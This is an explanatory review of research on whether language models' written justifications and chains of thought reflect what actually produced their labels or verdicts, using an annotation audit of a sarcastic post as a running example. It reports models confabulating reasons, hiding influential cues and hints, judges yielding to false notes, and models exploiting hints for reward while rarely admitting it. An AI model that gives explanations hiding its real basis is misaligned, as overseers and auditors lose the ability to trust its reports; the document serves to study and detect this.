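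For the last column, GPT-5 made small changes to the model's own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, this changed more than half the answers in every model, although removing the reasoning had changed few of them. A model can therefore already have an answer and still change it when the reasoning it is given implies another. So changing a label by inserting misleading reasoning doesn't show that the model's usual reasoning affected the label.

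The results for logical deduction are harder to interpret. The probe did worst there, which fits the idea that the models work out the answer as they write, but removing the reasoning changed at most a fifth of the answers. The removal test used only questions that the model had answered correctly, and these may have been the easier ones. The probe may also have missed information about the answer, since it reads one direction at one token, while a model that has to answer immediately still processes a few more tokens first. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, in 41 models that judge other texts, editing the activations could change the verdict at layers before the first one where a probe could read it. So a weak probe result is poor evidence that the answer was not yet settled.

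### Steering the answer

A successful probe may have found something that merely accompanies the answer. To find out whether the direction **d** affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was writing:

**h**′ = **h** + α**d**.

In this technique, called steering, a positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative α pushes it towards no. A strong push in any direction can disrupt a model, and a disrupted model that guesses between two options will change about half its answers. The researchers therefore compared steering along **d** with steering along a random vector of the same length, at right angles to **d**. Steering along **d** changed more answers in every model and on every task.

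The reasoning often changed to match the steered answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B originally answered that "telling on people" was inappropriate. When the researchers steered it towards yes, it equated telling on people with whistleblowing and described it as commendable. In a question about Lionel Messi, a steered model supported the wrong answer by stating he is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning the model invents a false premise from which the steered answer follows. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. One steered model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

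The reasoning behind the steered answers, however, was more often incoherent than confabulated. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify this reasoning and later checked 200 of its classifications for consistency. Of these 200 cases, 108 were incoherent, with both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Another 47 were confabulations, and 40 had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow.

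Steering shows that the direction found before the reasoning can influence the answer, which a probe alone can't establish. It doesn't show when the influence takes effect. The researchers steered the model at every token, including those of the final answer, so the steering may partly have influenced the final choice directly. It may also have worked through the text, with the false premise about Messi leading to the wrong answer. Cox and colleagues argue against this second possibility by pointing to cases where the premises stayed true and the answer changed anyway. That is a good argument for those cases, but they made up only a fifth of the sample. Stopping the steering just before the answer would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers leave this to future work.

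The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments with GPT-OSS-20B and found that the probes performed worse on every task except anachronisms. Even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9, steering had hardly any more effect than a random perturbation. They suggest that reasoning models may do more of their reasoning in the text they write.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found stronger effects in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call one of the software tools available to them. Probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 before the first token of reasoning. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. In one example, the user asked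 for a song and the only tool was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play the song, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Deciding whether to call a tool is more like assigning a label than solving a puzzle, which may explain some of the difference from GPT-OSS-20B. The two studies also used different models and steering strengths, so it's hard to be sure.

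### Why easy labels settle early

A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If those layers are enough to recognize an insult, the label can be available as soon as the model has read the post. A problem whose steps each depend on the previous result may need more computation than the layers provide, but the model can write down intermediate results and use them as input for later tokens. Post hoc justifications should therefore be more common in simple classification than in multi-step problems.

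Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using questions that mostly require recall (MMLU-Redux) and graduate-level science problems (GPQA-Diamond). At each stage of the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer by applying a probe to the activations, by cutting off the reasoning and forcing an answer, and by having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and say whether it pointed to an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before Gemini can, the activations contain information about the answer that the text does not yet show.

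They measured this as the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader became more accurate. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and only 0.012 on the science problems, where the two improved at nearly the same rate. For GPT-OSS-120B the gap between question types was smaller, with a difference of 0.435 on the recall questions and 0.227 on the science problems. In one recall question, about the term "New World Order", the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

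Some features of the text did correlate with real uncertainty. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider, backtrack or announce a realization when the probe was not highly confident throughout as when it was. A two-sentence justification for a label has little room for such signs.

Difficulty also depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning changed answers to addition problems less often when the problems were easier or the model was larger. On seven of their eight benchmarks, it changed the answers of a 175-billion-parameter model less often than those of a 13-billion-parameter model. A larger model may therefore choose immediately a label that a smaller one has to work out. Models in current use are often far larger than the five that Cox and colleagues tested, so they may settle on simple codes early at least as often. This is an extrapolation,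 and training matters as well as size.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, show that training can strongly affect whether a model settles on an answer before it writes its reasoning. They compared models' answers before and after chain of thought on five benchmarks, mostly of commonsense and analytical reasoning. Instruction-tuned models changed their answer in 25% of cases and full reasoning models in 24%. Distilled models, which developers train on the written reasoning of a stronger model, changed theirs in 65%. They also tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. It stayed mostly flat for instruction-tuned models, except on the hardest benchmark, but rose for distilled models, often sharply at the very end. Two of the models have 32 billion parameters and belong to the Qwen2.5 line, but the distilled one relied on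 its reasoning far more.

A strong initial preference can also shape what the model writes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how firmly three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters preferred an answer before any reasoning. They took the probability *pᵢ* that the model gave to each of *n* options when it answered directly, and calculated the entropy

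H = −(1 / log *n*) Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when it is evenly spread. With the three labels of the running example, probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 give an entropy of about 0.18, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give about 0.98.

Wan and colleagues found that when Mistral-7B strongly preferred one answer to a commonsense question, its reasoning was shorter, argued more for the answer it chose and gave fewer reasons against the others. The reasoning also tended to support the model's initial preference. They then gave Mistral-7B reasoning from another model that supported a different answer. Mistral-7B followed the supplied reasoning 83% of the time when its own preference was weak, but only 51% of the time when it was strong. They expect the problem to be worst in subjective tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, and deciding whether a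 post is sarcastic fits that description. They based this expectation on their own ranking of tasks, which only Mistral-7B's results matched closely.

These results suggest that, within one dataset, the label may be settled before the justification is written for some posts but not others. The model probably settles on a label at once for an open insult, whereas its reasoning may affect the label it gives a borderline post. The codebook rule could also matter. Applying "Hostile if it insults a politician" takes one judgment, but applying a rule with several conditions and exceptions looks more like solving a multi-step problem.

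A label that settles early can still be wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, calculated at each token of a response how strongly Qwen3-4B-Instruct would favour yes or no if the answer came next. They counted the answer as settled once the favoured option had a probability of at least 88% and stayed ahead until the answer appeared. When the model was asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, its answer appeared after about 43 tokens and had settled about 17 tokens earlier. When it was asked to compare two sums, its answer settled within roughly the first six tokens, about 31 tokens before it appeared. The model answered all the even-number questions correctly, but only 84% of the comparisons. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) likewise reports that internal signs of commitment in AI agents did not distinguish right conclusions from wrong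 ones.

### Post hoc justifications can be faithful

A post hoc justification, one written after the model has settled on a label, can still cite the sarcasm that led the model to choose "hostile". Lanham and colleagues state that post hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post hoc.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found cases where the answer was largely settled before the reasoning began and cases where it was not. They inserted hints at an answer into their prompts and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. In some distilled models, the probability of the hinted answer rose over the course of the reasoning, so the text helped to produce the answer even though it never acknowledged the hint. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the hinted answer was already highly probable before the reasoning began, even when the reasoning openly acknowledged the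 hint.

It still matters to an auditor whether a justification is post hoc. If the model needs the written steps to reach the label, those steps are at least part of how it got there. A post hoc justification played no part in producing the label, so it is accurate only if it happens to match what the model computed earlier. The tests in this section can't show whether it does, so finding that a justification is post hoc gives the auditor less reason to trust it but doesn't prove it false.

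Another objection is that a probe may predict the label before the model has decided on it. Suppose posts full of negative words nearly always lead the model, after some reasoning, to the label "hostile". A probe that detects negative words would then predict the label very well, even if the model needed the reasoning to reach it. Cox and colleagues accept part of this objection. When they translated their directions into words, they tended to get general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, and they think the probes detect such concepts rather than a stored answer.

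Removing the reasoning helps to show whether the probe detects a label the model has already settled on or only predicts what the reasoning will conclude. If it only predicts the conclusion, the answer should often change when the reasoning is removed. On social acceptability the answer almost never changed, so the case for early settling is strong for that task. But a model could reach the same answer in two ways, quickly when it has to answer immediately and more slowly through the written reasoning. The test therefore shows that the reasoning wasn't necessary, but it doesn't rule out that the reasoning contributed when it was present.

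Whether models reason mainly in their internal states is still debated. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), a position paper, argues that they do, but offers this as a default hypothesis rather than a conclusion about every task. The default seems reasonable for simple labels, but there is much less evidence about codebooks with complicated rules.

### Testing the senator post

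A team can run the truncation test without access to the model's activations. Suppose the model's full response to the senator post is: "The author says another speech is just what we needed. This is not meant literally. The codebook counts sarcasm as ridicule. Label: hostile." The team keeps the prompt the same and has the model give a label after none, one, two and all three sentences of the justification. It repeats each version several times, since labels can vary between runs.

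If the model already labels the post hostile when it has none of the justification's sentences, it didn't need the justification to reach that label. If the label starts out as supportive and becomes hostile only after "This is not meant literally", the written reasoning very probably helped. One post proves little, so the team should repeat the test on a sample that includes open insults, sarcasm and borderline cases, and report the share of labels that change in each group. With a reasoning model, the test works only if the team can switch off the hidden reasoning, because otherwise the model can reason its way to a label before it answers.

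The team could also replace the second sentence of the justification with "The author sincerely welcomes the speech". If the label stays hostile, the model is not simply basing it on the justification. If the label changes to supportive, an edited justification can change the model's label, but the model may still have settled on hostile before it wrote the original justification.

When a model reasons before it labels, the probability of the word "hostile" at the point where it writes the label doesn't show whether the label was settled before the justification. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains that the text has usually revealed the verdict by then, so the label just repeats it. The team needs to measure the probabilities before the justification, as Wan and colleagues did.

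With an open model, the team could build a probe from several hundred posts by comparing the model's activations on the posts it labels hostile with its activations on the rest. The team should also test the probe on sarcastic posts alone, because if most of the hostile posts contain swear words, the probe may only be detecting swear words. In that case, the team couldn't use it to learn how the model handles the senator post.

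Even if every test indicates that the label was settled early, the team still doesn't know whether the sarcasm or the senator's name determined it. The team has to run a counterfactual test on each to find out.

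## Influences on the label that the justification leaves out

A cue test is a counterfactual test in which the researcher changes a detail that shouldn't affect the label, such as the senator's name. If the label changes, the researcher checks whether the justification mentions that detail.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which all the cue studies below cite. They worded prompts to bias a model towards a particular answer and had it reason step by step. The model argued for the biased answer without revealing what had biased it. In the running example, a comparable bias would be a remark in the prompt that the post looks hostile. The models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the design. Some have planted hints for reasoning models, and others have tested models that judge texts, which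 is closer to annotation.

### Counting shifts and acknowledgements

A cue test produces two rates, and both are easy to misread. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) published raw numbers in *The Silent Judge* that show how these rates work. They gave GPT-4o 100 questions from a Reddit forum, each with two answers, and asked which answer was better and why. The prompt also gave the answers invented dates, 2025 for one and 1950 for the other. They ran every pair twice, swapping only the dates the second time.

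GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 pairs when that answer carried the 2025 date, and in 42 pairs when it carried the 1950 date. The verdict shift is

72% − 42% = 30 percentage points.

The acknowledgement rate is the share of justifications that mention the dates. None of the 200 justifications from the two runs mentioned them, so the rate is 0%.

The researchers define the verdict shift as the proportion of verdicts that change when the cues swap, but they calculate it as the difference above. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which GPT-4o picked whichever answer had the newer date, and *c* the number in which it picked whichever had the older one. The difference is *b* − *c* = 30, while the number of changed verdicts is *b* + *c*. If *c* is 0, 30 verdicts changed. But the totals of 72 and 42 also fit *b* = 58 and *c* = 28, in which case 86 changed. The difference measures a consistent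 preference for newer answers and gives only a minimum for the number of verdicts that the swap affected.

The acknowledgement rate depends on which justifications the researcher counts. Here it covers all 200, including those for pairs where the dates made no difference. A justification need not mention a date that didn't matter, so a low rate over all 200 can overstate how often justifications leave out a date that did. A rate of zero avoids this problem, because it means that none of the justifications for changed verdicts mentions the date.

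### Six judges and six kinds of cue

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, used the same design with six models and six kinds of cue. The cues were the text's date, its source (a person, an expert, a language model or unknown), and its author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The models judged 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories under each condition. The table shows the story results for the three cues that changed verdicts most. A positive shift means the model preferred stories with a recent date, a human author or an educated author.

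| Judge | Date: shift | Date: acknowledged | Human or AI author: shift | Human or AI author: acknowledged | Education: shift | Education: acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
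| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's preference for recent stories is the most striking result. Swapping the dates changed at least 71 of its 100 verdicts, but none of its justifications mentioned a date. Qwen mentioned education in 13% of its justifications, or 26 of 200. At least 74 of its verdicts changed, and those pairs have 148 justifications. Even if all 26 mentions were among them, at most 18% of the justifications for changed verdicts acknowledged the cue.

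On the factual questions, two of the models mentioned dates much more often, Gemma in 46% of its justifications and Qwen in 57%. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the cue didn't stop it from influencing them. On the stories, the same two models shifted almost as much but mentioned the dates in only 0% and 5% of justifications. One possible explanation is that a date sounds like a good reason when judging a factual answer, which may be outdated, but a poor one when judging a story. If so, the models mention a cue when it sounds like a good reason, and its absence from a justification is little evidence of whether it influenced the verdict. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

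Models can also mention a cue that has no consistent effect. On factual questions, Gemma referred to the author's ethnicity in 25% of its justifications and Qwen in 46%, but the shifts in their verdicts were 0 and −3 points. Someone who read only the justifications might suspect a racial bias that doesn't appear in the verdicts. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, though, so a shift of 0 doesn't prove that ethnicity never mattered. No model mentioned gender, and the shifts for gender ranged from about −6 to 4 points. With 100 pairs, shifts of that size amount to only a few verdicts, so the justifications are probably accurate in leaving gender out.

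All six models are now old, so the exact sizes of these shifts matter less than the gap between the shifts and the models' acknowledgements of them. The models had to give the verdict before the reason, so the study can't show whether they would have acknowledged these influences more often if they had written the reason first.

Some of the cues were arguably relevant. A reader might reasonably trust an expert's answer more, or doubt an explanation from 1950. But if a model relies on the date for a good reason, its justification should include that reason, and for most of these models it didn't.

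### From pairs of texts to single texts

A cue probably has a larger effect when a model judges pairs than when it codes posts. The judge has to choose one of two texts even when they are about equally good, so a slight preference for recent dates can decide the verdict. The instructions for the factual questions listed only correctness and clarity as criteria, whereas a codebook defines each label. Many posts in a typical collection are also clear cases, whose labels a weak cue won't change. Changing the name in the senator post will therefore probably produce a shift smaller than 71 points.

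Among the cue studies, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to coding. Seven models made yes-or-no decisions about one text at a time: whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student. A language model, rather than the researchers, read about 30 inputs from each task and proposed features that might influence the decision. For each feature, it then wrote two versions of every application, one that made the feature prominent and one that removed it.

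The researchers used a statistical test for paired outcomes to find features that changed decisions more often in one direction than the other. They then read the chains of thought for the applications whose decision had changed. If more than 30% of these cited a feature as a reason, the researchers counted it as acknowledged and excluded it. The remaining features shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points, much less than most of the shifts in the table above. They included gender and ethnicity but also writing style and fluency in Spanish.

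Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application with identical finances, one of which had an extra sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one version, saying the debt-to-income ratio was too high, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither chain of thought cited religion. A reviewer who saw only one of them would probably accept it, because the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared. The same could happen with the senator post, where the model might call "Just what we needed" mockery under one name and mild weariness under another.

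The researchers also separated citing a feature as a reason from merely repeating it, since a chain of thought that restates the whole application will mention nearly everything in it. Two people who sorted 100 samples this way agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74), and the model that did the sorting in the experiments matched their consensus in 84% of cases. Still, the line was hard to draw in practice. Grok 4.1 Fast, for instance, often mentioned an applicant's background only to call it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The researchers count such a dismissal as acknowledgement, which is generous, because if the background did change the decision, the dismissal is more misleading than not mentioning the background at all.

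Not all shifts in decisions about single texts are small. Some party names in the study by Vallejo Vera and Driggers changed the coding of single manifesto statements much more, although coders might argue that a party's name is legitimate evidence of what an ambiguous statement means. The size of the shift evidently depends on the cue and the codebook, as well as on whether the model sees one text or two.

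### Contradictions without an inserted cue

The cue test finds only the influences that somebody thought to change or that a model proposed. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, inserted no cue. They asked models factual questions in two forms, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. One answer must be yes and the other no, so a model that gives the same answer to both has contradicted itself.

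In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, on the grounds that the river is in the northern hemisphere and the salt flat in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, this time on the grounds that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Either argument might seem acceptable alone, but the model can't have applied the same standard to both questions.

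The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. They called a pair unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5%.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

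These conditions make it unlikely that a pair would count as unfaithful because of a single slip or an obscure fact. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed a small amount of extended reasoning, had two unfaithful pairs (0.04%).

Differences in recall could explain some of the contradictions, but not all of them. The wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls, and the model may then reason faithfully from those facts. This could explain a median of 52% of a model's unfaithful pairs, in which the facts changed between the two versions but the argument did not. It can't explain a median of 18%, in which the model used the same facts but changed its argument. The researchers also found signs of the bias in the models' activations before the reasoning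 began, though they consider this evidence preliminary.

A team could borrow the method by asking in separate prompts whether the senator post is hostile and whether it is free of hostility. Two yeses would contradict each other, and their justifications would show how the model argued for both. However, the method depends on questions with strictly opposite answers. When Arcuschin and colleagues removed ambiguous questions more thoroughly, the range of unfaithfulness rates fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. Sarcasm and hostility are much vaguer than release dates, so some apparent contradictions would come from the wording of the codebook. The researchers expect unfaithfulness to be harder to detect where several answers are defensible.

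### When the justification changes but the label does not

A justification can also mention a cue that did not change the label. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries and explained their verdicts. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, so they were nearly equal in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

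The prompts claimed that a language model had written one summary and that an older program, which extracts sentences from the document, had written the other. The researchers compared five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** the labels that the researchers treated as correct.
- **Flip:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** credible-looking badges that carry no information.
- **Reveal-After:** swapped labels, followed by the correct ones after the model has given its verdict.

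To study the justifications separately, the researchers took the cases where a model gave the same verdict with swapped labels as with none. They turned each justification into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distance between the two:

δ = (1 − cos) / 2,

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A distance of 0 means the justifications are equivalent and 1 means they are as different as possible. Tapwal and colleagues report distances of about 0.75 to 0.81 across the models and conditions, and conclude that the models substantially rewrote their justifications while keeping their verdicts.

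That figure seems too high. A distance of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, which would be very odd for two justifications of the same verdict on the same summaries. In another experiment, where the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the same measure gave only 0.14 to 0.18 with the same simple prompt. They also define a second measure, the share of justifications whose distance exceeds a threshold, and the higher numbers may come from that. The justifications did change, but it's unclear by how much. Almost any edit to a prompt can also change a model's phrasing, so justifications that are worded differently may still give the same reasons.

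The study tries to address this by measuring whether the justifications sounded more like a description of the summary that the labels favored. A score of 1 would mean that every justification matched the favored label. Mistral-7B scored about 0.43, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three models scored 0.10 or less. But justifications written without any labels could also resemble one description more than the other, and the study gives no score for those. The evidence that labels influenced the content of the justifications is therefore suggestive at best.

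A changed justification can matter to an auditor even when the label stays the same. Suppose a model labels a post about a senator hostile and keeps that label when the senator's name is changed, but its justification switches from "mocks the senator" to "attacks the senator's record". If the basis for the label was the same both times, at least one justification misdescribes it. If the basis changed with the name, a test that compared only labels would miss the change.

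### Recording the evidence before judging

Tapwal and colleagues also tried to prevent cues from influencing verdicts. Their method, Proof-Before-Preference, splits the judgment into steps. The model first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, with supporting quotations, and gives no verdict. It then scores the summaries using only these notes, which can no longer be changed, and the scores determine the verdict. For comparison, the researchers also used a simpler prompt, in which they told the model to consider the same four criteria but to give its verdict and explanation together.

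The table shows the 1,000 verdicts of Gemma 2 9B under three of the conditions. Each cell gives the number of ties, verdicts for summary 1 and verdicts for summary 2, in that order.

| Prompt | Blind | Truth | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with brief explanation | 0 / 540 / 460 | 0 / 1000 / 0 | 0 / 800 / 200 |
| Four criteria, then verdict | 840 / 97 / 63 | 215 / 680 / 105 | 210 / 683 / 107 |
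| Evidence recorded first | 937 / 34 / 29 | 925 / 39 / 36 | 923 / 39 / 38 |

Labels changed the model's verdicts a lot under the first two prompts, but hardly at all when the model recorded its evidence first. The other four models showed the same contrast and were also much less likely to revise their verdicts when the researchers revealed the correct labels.

The result is weaker than it looks, because recording the evidence first mostly produced ties. Ties were the right answer for these near-identical summaries, but a model that nearly always declares a tie will seem unaffected by any label. A fairer test would use summaries that clearly differ in quality, so that the model has to detect the difference while ignoring the label. The study doesn't report how the method performs on such pairs. The prompt also showed the labels while the model was taking notes, and they could have influenced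 which quotations it chose.

If Gemma simply preferred whichever summary had the language-model label, swapping the labels in the Flip condition should have reversed its preference, but it favored summary 1 in both cases. The main text interprets such results as little sign that models follow the labels, while the appendix interprets them as strong influence from misleading labels. Adding labels clearly affected the verdicts, but it isn't clear that their meaning did. When given two copies of the same summary, the models declared a tie at least 97% of the time, regardless of the labels.

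Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied more recent models that could gather evidence by running code and inspecting files before judging whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion to the model's earlier verdict. Across five datasets, the note overturned 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts.

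The researchers then required the judge to work out the task's criteria, cite a specific observation for each one, and pass the work only if every criterion had support. The note still led the judge to overturn 16% of correct verdicts. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts worked better, reducing the figure to 5%, but it also reduced the share of the judge's wrong verdicts that were corrected because of the note, from 30% to 12%.

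Citing evidence did so little because the judges seldom lacked it. In 67% of the harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated much as before and stated the right conclusion, then changed its verdict to agree with the note. In one case, it confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had transferred correctly but still gave the work a failing verdict. Brown and colleagues used other language models to classify these reversals, so the percentages are approximate. Their procedure also separated note-taking from judging less strictly than Proof-Before-Preference does, and it isn't a direct test of that method.

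The nearest equivalent in coding is a prompt that contains a label from an earlier coder or a cheaper model. If the prompt includes a claim that a senior coder marked the senator post as supportive, the model may quote the sarcasm correctly and still return "supportive". Asking for quotations won't reliably prevent this. The simplest solution is to remove irrelevant details from the prompt, but names can't always be removed, because the model may need them to know whom the post is about.

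### Does silence about a cue make a justification unfaithful?

A defender of the justifications could say that cues mostly change the label in close cases. If sarcasm had almost been enough to get the post labeled hostile, and the senator's name only added the little that was missing, then "the author uses sarcasm" still gives the main reason. People also explain their decisions by giving the main reason, and they aren't usually expected to list every small influence.

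To see when this defense works, suppose for simplicity that the language model chooses "hostile" when the support for that label exceeds 1.0, and that the sarcasm and the name each add some support.

| Case | Support from sarcasm | Support from name | Label with the name | Label with a neutral name | Is "sarcasm" a faithful reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy sarcasm | 2.0 | 0.2 | Hostile | Hostile | Yes |
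| Close case | 0.9 | 0.2 | Hostile | Not hostile | Incomplete |
| Name alone | 0.0 | 1.2 | Hostile | Not hostile | No |

In the close case, removing either the sarcasm or the name would have changed the label from hostile, so both contributed to it. A justification that cites only the sarcasm is therefore incomplete, though not false. Where the name alone produced the label, the same justification is false. A cue test that changes only the name can't tell the two cases apart, because the label changes in both. The team also has to remove the sarcasm while keeping the name, and see whether the label changes.

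Some labels change for reasons unrelated to the cue. In the loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, each model answered each version of an application once, so part of the difference between versions may be ordinary variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 applications. The reported p-value (about 9 in 10 million) implies that roughly 350 decisions changed, around 220 in favor of the minority religion and 130 against it. If the 130 are mostly random, about as many of the 220 probably are too, which would leave about 90 decisions that changed because of religion.

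Religion appeared as a reason in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. If most of those changes were random, most of the responses that didn't mention religion were right to leave it out, and the rate among decisions that religion did affect could be much higher or lower. Running each version several times would help separate random changes from those caused by religion. Randomness is much less of a concern for Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on the stories, where the shift was 71 points and the researchers had set the model to minimize random variation.

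Even if each omission is minor, the effects can add up. Suppose a model labels 5,000 posts about each of two senators, and one senator's name makes a hostile label 3 percentage points more likely. That adds about 150 hostile labels for that senator. Nearly all of them could be close cases with justifications that correctly point to sarcasm in the post. A reviewer could read and accept all 150 justifications, and the team would still report a difference in hostility that comes from the names.

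## Hidden reasoning, visible justifications and provider summaries in reasoning models

Labeling an item with a reasoning model can produce three texts, but the annotator may see only one or two of them. The first is the raw reasoning, or full chain of thought. The second is a summary of that reasoning, which some providers supply in its place. The third is the justification, which is part of the visible answer.

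For the senator post, the raw reasoning might be several hundred words long and include the remark that people often mock this senator online, so the post is probably hostile. The summary might read "Considered whether the post is sarcastic", and the justification might cite the codebook's sarcasm rule. The team could find a sign that the senator's name played a part only in the raw reasoning.

Which texts a team receives depends on the provider and the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can keep its raw reasoning. In 2024, OpenAI withheld the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, and showed users a summary. Anthropic and Google introduced summaries for some of their models in 2025. This can change with each model version, so a team has to check the documentation for the version it uses. Young (2026) notes in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* that the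 varying amounts of processing make it hard to compare proprietary models with open-weight ones.

A summary can also leave out a reason that appears in the raw reasoning. If a summary omits the senator's name, a reader can't tell whether the raw reasoning omitted it too. None of the experiments below compares a summary with the reasoning behind it, so their rates for raw reasoning don't apply to summaries.

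### Hints that reasoning models leave out

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the cue test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how often the model acknowledged a hint that had influenced its answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which builds on their design, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so length does not show that the reasoning is complete.

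Chen and colleagues also found that training models on the correctness of their answers raised the rate only modestly before it levelled off. When such training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

As in the loan experiments, some answers change by chance. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, checked this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 science questions twice, without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. In an evaluation where the hint points to the correct answer, those 16 would look like unacknowledged use of the hint. METR says that Anthropic's follow-up work corrects for guesses spread evenly over all the options, but a model that has ruled out one or two options guesses only among the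 rest.

### The reasoning compared with the answer

Young's studies use responses from 12 open-weight reasoning models to 498 exam questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. Five of the hints were text:

- a Stanford professor's opinion
- a claim that the model had given this answer before
- metadata containing an answer key
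- a note on which answer the automated grader expects
- an answer obtained through unauthorized access to the key.

For the remaining hint, Young moved the wrong answer to the top of the list.

In *Lie to Me*, Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for keywords such as "professor" or "unauthorized". The table shows how often each contained a keyword when the model had switched to the hinted answer.

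| Model | Keyword in the reasoning | Keyword in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 models | 87.5% | 28.6% |

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* checks both the reasoning and the answer text for hint-related keywords in 10,506 responses that gave the hinted answer. A keyword appeared in both texts in 32.4% of responses, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer text in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. When the answer text contained a keyword, the reasoning almost always did too (3,402 of 3,450 cases). But when the answer text contained none, the reasoning still did in 82% of cases (5,820 of 7,056). An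 answer text that doesn't mention the hint is therefore very poor evidence that the reasoning didn't mention it.

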